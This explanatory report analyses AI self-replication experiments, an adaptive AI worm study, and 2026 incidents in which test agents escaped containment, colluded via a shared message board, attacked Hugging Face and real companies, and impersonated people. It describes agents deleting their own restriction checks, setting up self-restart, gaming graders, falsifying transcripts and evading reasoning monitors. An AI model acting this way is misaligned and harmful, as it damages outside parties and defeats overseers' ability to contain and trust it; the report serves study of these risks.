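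Palisade directly ordered its agents to break in and copy themselves, so the results show capability, not propensity. The distinction hardly matters if a criminal gives the order, but it matters a great deal for the chance that an agent spreads on its own initiative. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the measured ability rose. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took its own parameters in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

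### Cheaper hardware

The need for expensive graphics processors seems to be the limit weakening fastest. Qwen3.5-122B runs on two H100s, data-center processors that together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Qwen3.6-27B did better in the test on a single A100, an older processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour. At 27 billion parameters, it is also small enough for the best consumer graphics cards. More machines can therefore host a copy, even if none becomes easier to break into.

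In October 2026, Anthropic researchers tested small models on much cheaper hardware, the kind of processors found in smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in a row. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests.

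No model in these experiments both fits on a TV box and copies itself reliably. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think small self-replicating agents could follow soon after. If the success rates of the individual steps multiply, as they did in Palisade's test, small models could keep failing the full sequence until shortly before they can complete it. But the projected timing could be too early, because it extends a trend from simplified tests to strangers' devices.

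Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Self-copying programs are old, and so is the problem of owners who never clean infected machines. A program that can work out how to run on a device its author never considered would be new. Zhou and Freeman expect such an agent to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, so defenders would have far longer to respond than they had with the Slammer worm. But defenders would have no central point to shut off, and would have to find the copies in people's homes.

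## Experiments on worms that adapt to each target

WannaCry had one way into a computer, and Microsoft's patch closed it. An agent can look for a weakness in each machine it reaches and work out an attack on the spot. A patch still closes one flaw, but the agent can keep looking for others.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and the security company CleverHans tested a worm of this kind in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). They released it 15 times in an isolated imitation of a company network and let it run for a week each time. The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and small connected devices such as a camera and a printer. Each machine had at least one planted weakness. Some were published software flaws, and others were mistakes in design or setup, such as default passwords.

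Each run began with a single agent that had no information about the network. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A machine counted as taken over only if the agent got full administrator rights, which is more access than it needs to copy itself.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses the experiment and reports that, in an average week-long run, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took over 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). Some runs reached seven generations of copies, each started by the one before.

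### What a patch would have changed

One of the 33 machines had the Windows flaw that WannaCry used. The worm took over that machine in eight of the 15 runs, so patching it would have lowered the average of 23.1 machines per run by only about half a machine. A worm that relied on that flaw alone could have taken over one machine at most.

The contrast comes partly from the researchers' decision to give most of the machines different weaknesses. In a real company, hundreds of computers may run the same software, and one patch can protect them all.

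The experiment shows that an agent can find different holes in different machines. Nobody patched anything during the runs, so they didn't test what Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, says of the worm in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026): "Patch one hole, and it finds another." The experiment doesn't show how often an agent finds a second way into a machine after the owner has closed the first, and some machines may have no second way in.

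The worm could also exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training data ended. Three machines had such flaws, disclosed in April and May 2026, and the agent could look up published information about them. It took control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), better than its average on the network. For two of the flaws, it had a document with public exploit instructions, so the test measured its ability to apply new instructions rather than to discover new flaws. The ability to apply new instructions is still a problem for defenders, because real attackers exploited the third flaw within ten hours of its disclosure and few companies patch everything that quickly.

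According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a risk model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the main bottleneck for worms like WannaCry is developing "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, need no action by a user and give the attacker high privileges. Worms that adapt to each target avoid this bottleneck. The Toronto worm could use a collection of ordinary weaknesses because no single one had to work everywhere.

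### What retries add

Guan and colleagues report that 44% of single attempts to take over a machine succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 44% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.56⁴, or 90%, in four attempts and 99% in eight.

But the machines differed enormously. One fell at the first attempt in all 15 runs, and another fell once in 54 attempts. Sorting the 33 machines by difficulty into three equal groups gives these totals:

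| Machines | Attempts | Successes | Success rate per attempt | Taken over by the end of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 11 | 206 | 154 | 75% | 93% |
| Middle 11 | 294 | 117 | 40% | 75% |
| Hardest 11 | 496 | 66 | 13% | 40% |

(The last column leaves out ten runs for one machine that the researchers had set up incorrectly.)

At each machine's own success rate, four independent attempts per machine would take over an average of 76% of the machines, and eight would take over 86%. Retries quickly succeed on the easy machines, leaving the hard ones. On the hardest machine, only one of 54 attempts succeeded. At that rate, an even chance of success would require about 37 attempts, or about ten weeks, since the worm made fewer than four attempts a week on that machine. A single success is too little data for a reliable rate, but the machine was clearly much harder to take over than the average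 one.

The 44% appears to be an average over machines, not over attempts. The table records 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%, while the average of the 33 machines' success rates is about 45%. The higher figure applies to a first attempt on a machine chosen at random. It overstates the success rate of a worm that has been running for days, because most of the machines left by then are hard ones.

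The attempts weren't independent either. Copies shared the passwords they found, so a machine that had resisted every attack could become easy to break into once a copy elsewhere found its password. An attack could also leave its target unresponsive, which spoiled the next attempt.

### Adaptation at the cost of speed

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network, while Slammer spread across the whole internet in minutes. It was so much slower because adapting to each target took hundreds of calls to its model.

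Growth was also roughly linear at first and then slowed, although copying normally produces exponential growth. Guan and colleagues attribute the slowing to the network's limited size and the difficulty of the remaining machines. The computing setup may also have contributed, because each run could process only about ten model requests at a time, so extra copies may have had to wait for one another.

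If the number of agents rose evenly from one to about 17 over five days, about nine were running on average, and each made a new copy roughly every three days. To outpace that average rate, defenders would have had to find and remove each copy in less than about three days. They would have had to be quicker in the first days, when there were few agents and plenty of easy targets.

Zhou and Freeman, who also expect a slow worm, based their estimate on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices. At its peak, Kimwolf had infected more than two million machines, most of them off-brand TV boxes. They consider the estimate rough because it rests on one type of gadget and one past outbreak, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). Their tests of the full copying process also ran with some security measures removed, according to The Korea Times'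 *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Neither team measured how fast such a worm would spread on a defended network.

Other experimental worms spread through AI applications without breaking into any computer. Morris II (2024), which Guan and colleagues call RAGworm, was a piece of text that passed between AI email assistants. An assistant retrieved the text from stored messages and sent it on to others. ClawWorm (March 2026) also spread through AI applications. Both worms use the applications' models to pass the attack along, whereas the Toronto worm uses its model to plan the attack.

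### Borrowed computing power

In the main runs, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of graphics processors instead of the machines the worm took over, because the researchers had only 30 processors for 15 simultaneous runs. The worm therefore copied its harness but not the model's parameters. Each copy sent its requests back through the copies before it to the first machine, which passed them to the pool, so cutting off the first machine would have left every copy without a model.

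The researchers tested the missing step separately, on the five machines designated to have a suitable processor. The agent started with administrator rights and had to install and run the model, then launch a copy that used it. The agent succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts (95% interval about 51% to 82%). Copying only the harness succeeded in 94% of attempts.

A worm doesn't need to complete this step on every machine. In the Toronto design, copies on weak machines send their requests to copies on machines that can run the model. This could increase *s*, the suitable share of machines. In the earlier example where few vulnerable machines had enough memory for a model, *s* would rise from 1% to 20%, because every machine with a security hole would become suitable.

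But the copies then depend on a few machines. Guan and colleagues argue that the design has no single point of failure, because requests move to another processor when one goes down. That only helps while another processor is available. The worm took over about four of the five designated machines per run, and at a 69% success rate about three of those would have run the model. Defenders who disconnected all three would have stopped the other copies from planning, unless the worm also had a model running outside the network.

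The researchers also helped the agent copy its harness. It kept making mistakes when installing the software a new copy needed, so they built tools that packaged the code, installed it and started the copy. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it took over. The model still had to solve problems when a tool failed, but the 88% partly reflects the researchers' engineering. A criminal could write similar tools, so the result is better evidence of what someone could build than of what an agent could do unaided.

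### A network without defenders

The test network had no antivirus software, no active firewalls and nothing that monitored the machines for intruders. Every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide, and its activity followed consistent patterns that a monitoring system could look for.

Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, described the experiment to Live Science as a proof of concept in "a target-rich test environment". He thinks even basic monitoring could have flagged some of the worm's scanning and repeated attacks. The experiment provides no evidence that this worm could have hidden better, though a future one might. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats the study as stronger evidence of adaptation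 than of covert operation. It notes that dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected machines would still block the worm's routes.

The lack of hardened machines in the experiment may matter as much as the lack of monitoring. Planting a weakness on every machine put *s* close to 100% for a worm with access to a model. If only one machine in ten had had a usable weakness, the worm would have had to work out which ones to attack. When it failed to identify a weakness in the tests, it had usually hallucinated a different one or fixated on a harmless service. On a well-secured machine, any weakness it reported would be false, and it could use hundreds of model calls on attacks that could not work.

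The 15 runs can't show how much this would slow the worm, because they all used the same network. They give a fairly good idea of how results vary by chance on those 33 machines, but little idea of how results would vary between companies.

### Restrictions inside the worm's reach

The researchers expected the worm to gain full control of the virtual machines, so they put the controls that kept it off the internet on the physical servers underneath. As an extra precaution, the agent's code contained a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack. At various points, the agent found the list and removed the address of the machine it planned to attack next, which showed why the internet controls needed to be on the physical servers.

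Another check made each copy shut down unless it was running in a virtual machine. A bug in the check stopped some legitimate copies from starting, and several times the agent read the error message, found the code responsible and deleted the check. Nobody had told the agent to tamper with either restriction. These episodes show that an agent may remove a restriction it can edit, but they are poor evidence of what an agent with an ordinary job would do, because this one had been told to spread.

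The outer controls held throughout. A later review found a minor gap in the firewall rules that could have let a copy of the worm send data to some of the laboratory's own services, but not receive replies. Guan and colleagues recommend that independent experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the science.

One run, which the researchers left out of the main results, showed how hard it can be to remove a worm completely. They had accidentally packaged the worm's code with a file of administrator passwords for the test network. The agents found the file, shared the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the agents by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave of copies. Changing the passwords would have taken away the remaining agent's advantage.

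In two other runs, the agent set up its machine to automatically restart a copy of the worm if someone stopped it. The harness's instructions didn't include this either. An administrator who stopped the running program and moved on to the next machine would have left the worm in place.

### Whether better models would overcome the failures

Guan and colleagues expect the worm to fail less often as models improve. Most of the failures were technical. The agent identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but took over the machine in only 44%. In 66% of the attempts that found the weakness but didn't take over the machine, the agent chose a suitable attack and then made a mistake in the code or in its use of a tool. If a better model avoided all of those mistakes and every corrected attack worked, the success rate per attempt would rise to about 69%.

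This part of their expectation seems sound. Developers train models heavily on writing code and using tools, and the Toronto worm used a fairly small model from 2025. Claude models improved quickly at similar work in Palisade's tests. Open-weight models that fit on one processor have also improved.

Guan and colleagues also argue more broadly, but with less support, that the threat doesn't depend on the present model's limits or on the hiding features they left out. Better code would get the worm into more vulnerable machines, but it wouldn't create weaknesses on machines that have none. Some attacks also failed because the agent hadn't found the password it needed. The experiment didn't test whether a worm could survive among people who were looking for it. Defenders can use better models too, and Guan and colleagues recommend that companies use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers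 do.

They also expect the worm to get faster as hardware and models become more efficient. If the speed of model calls determines how fast the worm spreads, making them ten times faster would cut the time to reach half the network from five days to 12 hours. That would still be far slower than Slammer, but the worm could spread that far overnight, before the staff of many companies arrived for work.

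## Incidents in which agents acted outside their tests

The Toronto worm was instructed to spread, but in 2026 agents with no such instruction acted against real companies and people outside their tests. OpenAI disclosed the largest case on July 21. Anthropic disclosed three others on July 30, and in August AISI reported one from its own testing. Each began in a cybersecurity test, where an agent has to break into a mock target and the developer's usual filters against hacking are turned off.

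### From a missing file to a message board

OpenAI ran its tests in containers with no direct connection to the internet. Agents often need to install software, so the company let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a storage program hosted on its research network. Many of the agents used the same login. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to this shared service.

On May 8, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It tried to get online through Artifactory and failed. On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. By May 26, agents had used the board to help reach the internet through a flaw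 in Artifactory. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

On June 26, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised the responders that they didn't need to stop it. The agents continued until their traffic caused an Artifactory outage on July 4. Responders then found the intrusion, rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared login and blocked the routes they knew about. According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders did not yet recognize that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. Tests resumed on July 7.

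Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and by that evening they had a new message board. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but OpenAI had trained its research model, which ran most of these agents, during the weeks when the first board and the internet access existed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reconstructs the following days from the agents' messages and transcripts. It reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models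 and datasets.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without the filters that customers get.

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that someone had exposed online and posted them on the board. Early on July 11, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal data. Another agent ran its own commands on those servers that afternoon. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server process to having administrator access on several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

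Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but they don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data. On July 19, agents in further tests broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems and set off an alert. While investigating, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face logins, and on July 20 the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public a day later.

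### A test that many agents could not pass

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag, a piece of secret data that proves the attack worked. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the vulnerability doesn't give an attacker enough control.

OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

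The agents did not need Hugging Face to get the flags. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had also read the published ExploitGym paper, and they inferred from it that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's version had no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

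The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The grader was the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or transcripts for about 30, although the two motives are hard to separate.

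On either account, the agents were acting to get a passing score. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, likewise concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from an account the agents had no right to use. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

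Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications by the agents in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. But OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

OpenAI traces these habits partly to training, where some tasks were also accidentally impossible. In one, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. The frequency of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about the same, but the serious cases rose sharply.

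### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the data they saw was from July 7 or later. They did not examine the warning signs in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own cloud systems, OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI's report is the main account of all of these. Their agreement also excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

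They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked. To check how complete their data was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. From this, they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

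The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. This used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The investigators caught the model making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The message count comes from a fairly complete record, but the findings about motives depend much more on the model's judgment.

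### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on simulated networks. The agents did not have to break out to reach the internet, because AISI allowed access so that they could download tools. In ten of 122 runs, between July 25 and 28, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

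In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no harm, but it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

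Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%. One common 95% interval for such a rate, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96. This gives 4.5% to 14.4%. The same calculation for each model gives very different results:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
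|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, the same behavior would have appeared in about 26 of them.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent, and some were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so counting actions would exaggerate the evidence even more than counting runs does.

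Even a perfect estimate for this test would not apply to ordinary use. AISI asked the agents to hack something, gave them open internet access, turned off the developers' filters and did not tell them to leave real people alone. Mistakes in some prompts also made the challenge look impossible without going out of bounds. A user who asks an agent to fix a payment bug creates none of these conditions. The rate in ordinary use could be thousands of times lower, but these 122 runs can't show whether it is.

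AISI notes that in some runs, the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The faulty prompts therefore do not fully explain the behavior.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told its agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach it because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

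Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs, it attacked the real company instead and obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of data. It identified the system as real in all four runs but did not stop. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and it used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

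These incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That fraction isn't a rate of misbehavior, because nobody has published how many of the runs could actually reach the internet. The search also missed some runs that could. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among the missed runs, which had occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

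In July, Anthropic called the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to give the models the right goals and limits), because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By August 31, it was blaming "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

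In September, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to having relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. To test those beliefs, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

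Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because when researchers restarted its run, it kept attacking in most of the repeats.

One of Anthropic's new monitors reads a model's reasoning after a run to look for sabotage or recklessness. In a retrospective test, it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Other safeguards did better in the same test, and the filters on one of Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three of the original incidents.

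### Smaller incidents in tests and internal use

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers less serious behavior. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

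*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic rated the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal. It also halted live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (The Hacker News, 2026).

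These cases are milder, but some come from Anthropic's internal use of Claude rather than from tests, so they are somewhat better evidence that an agent may get around a restriction during normal work. Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organizations involved, and it didn't report the total number of tasks, so readers can't calculate a rate.

### Faulty tests or capable agents

One can read the summer's incidents as a series of mistakes in setting up tests, which better engineering would prevent. The other reading is that capable agents will keep finding such mistakes, because no large system is free of them. The three sets of incidents don't bear on this question equally:

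| | OpenAI | Anthropic, July and September reports | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the testers intend to allow internet access? | No | No | Yes |
| How did agents reach the internet? | Through flaws they found | Through a connection left open by mistake | Through the connection provided |
| Did agents help one another? | Yes, hundreds of them | No | Yes, by leaving accounts and instructions |

The first reading explains Anthropic's incidents well. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and that seems right. AISI also chose to allow internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Neither case shows that an agent can defeat a working barrier, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their sandbox.

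OpenAI's agents, by contrast, did defeat barriers, using at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory between June 26 and July 13. OpenAI had fixed the problems it knew about by July 6, but agents were back online within two days. This suggests that a single faulty setting does not explain the June break-in.

Still, Artifactory was one piece of software, and an enormous number of agents had reason to attack it. It may have been unusually weak. A design without a shared service would have given the agents fewer places to look. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

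OpenAI also tested how much its normal safeguards would have helped. The harness and system prompt (standing instructions) that customers get could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI got them after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Those seven might never have formed a working group, but they might have included the agent that found the logins.

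An escape requires a route out, an attempt and a success. Setup mistakes mostly explain the route out, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it recognized as real, or why some AISI agents targeted outsiders when they could have solved their challenge. Better training may make agents less likely to do this. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world.

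On balance, the evidence favors the second reading for persistent agents with hacking tasks, because fixing known flaws did not keep OpenAI's agents contained. The evidence is much weaker for agents with ordinary jobs.

The problem began before the cluster of disclosures in July and August. Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January, and Anthropic found it seven months later only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Other developers may have similar incidents in records that nobody has searched.

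### What tests of single agents could not have predicted

Some of the danger was visible in single agents. For example, the agent that tried to get online on May 8 had an impossible task and no help. Before releasing a model, Anthropic now also runs a test that has no permitted solution. Its earlier checks had never combined such a task with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

Testing a single agent could not have shown how the agents would divide up work. The agent that started the main board had an impossible task and a limited budget. When a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first agent passed on its notes. The new agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the new agent.

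Agents also ran experiments that made sense only in a group. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so an agent working alone can't learn how the grader treats that answer. With a message board, agents near the end of their budgets could set up a script to report back after they had stopped. Others risked breaking their own test environments to learn something the rest could use. One agent agreed to stop delaying after another argued that its sacrifice would save hundreds.

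Whether an agent joined the attack depended heavily on what the others had already done. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90% once one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. Those agents had mostly gone looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% figure can't be extended to all agents. But a test of one agent against Hugging Face, with no stolen login and no other agents, would not have measured how likely agents were to join under these conditions.

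Sharing also lets one agent's rare success spread to the others. Suppose each of 700 agents has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way into a system. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%, whether or not they communicate. If they work alone, an average of 0.7 agents get in. If the first to succeed gives the others a working method, the average is about 350. Each agent would score the same on a test of individual ability in both cases.

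The agents could also build on each other's partial progress. One found the logins and then a way to read internal data, a second reproduced that method and posted it, and a third used the group's work to run commands. No agent had to complete the whole attack, much as in the earlier example of an escape split into saved pieces.

The cooperation was often clumsy. Agents overwrote one another's work and impersonated one another by accident. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The group had only about four days to develop its methods. A larger group would not necessarily have achieved proportionally more.

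Agents could also build on the work of agents that had run earlier. On July 19, agents in a separate test found keys and code that the earlier ones had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator control. The later agents ran on a different model, and the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before.

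## How agents are used once they are widely deployed

Most of the agents in those incidents were taking hacking tests with the usual filters turned off. Ordinary users give agents more routine work, such as fixing bugs or sorting email, and can interrupt them at any time. Developers' usage records show how often people interrupt them.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and new users tend to give agents less freedom.

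Long turns are rare, but they matter most for containment, and wide use produces many of them. A hypothetical product with ten million turns a day would have 10,000 turns longer than 45 minutes every day.

Some users have since described far longer runs. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) reports a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for a phone app in 14.6 hours. One agent managed the others and approved their plans, and two more reviewed each feature. The model worked for only 26% of that time, or about 3.8 hours, so the run's length overstates the work done. But an agent waiting for a test to finish still has its passwords and network access. In another case from November 2026, rulestack reports in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* that a single prompt kept Claude Code going for 23 hours. Both accounts come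 from enthusiasts, so they show what current products allow but not what is typical.

Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, provides broader evidence. *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that this share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year, so it was probably around 3% in January. A model estimated the task lengths, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data. Someone who delegated one such task counts the same as someone who does so daily, so the share of tasks that are this long must be much smaller.

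### From approving to interrupting

In Anthropic's data, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned off its approval prompts completely in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step.

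That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the figures. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted agents more from the start, and warier people may have quit earlier. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

The reasons users interrupted Claude are less reassuring than how often they did. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the second was that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Users were evidently paying attention to whether the work was going well, but we can infer little from this about whether they would notice an agent reading a password file it didn't need.

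People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Both figures are probably too high, because the model used to classify the calls sometimes mislabeled calls with no human involvement as having some.

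Agents can also stop themselves to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are useful when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but they are a weaker safeguard when it has convinced itself to continue, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests.

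Developers are also using agents to approve other agents' actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that Codex stops for a person's approval roughly 200 times less often when a separate agent reviews its requests.

This saves people from constant prompts, but many now supervise several agents at once. More than 10% of Codex users run three or more at some point each week, according to Johnston and colleagues. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of Claude Code users still run only one or two at a time. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that some of the heaviest users said the supervision left them mentally exhausted.

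### Why use lags behind capability

At the start of 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, while only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between what models can handle and what people let them do.

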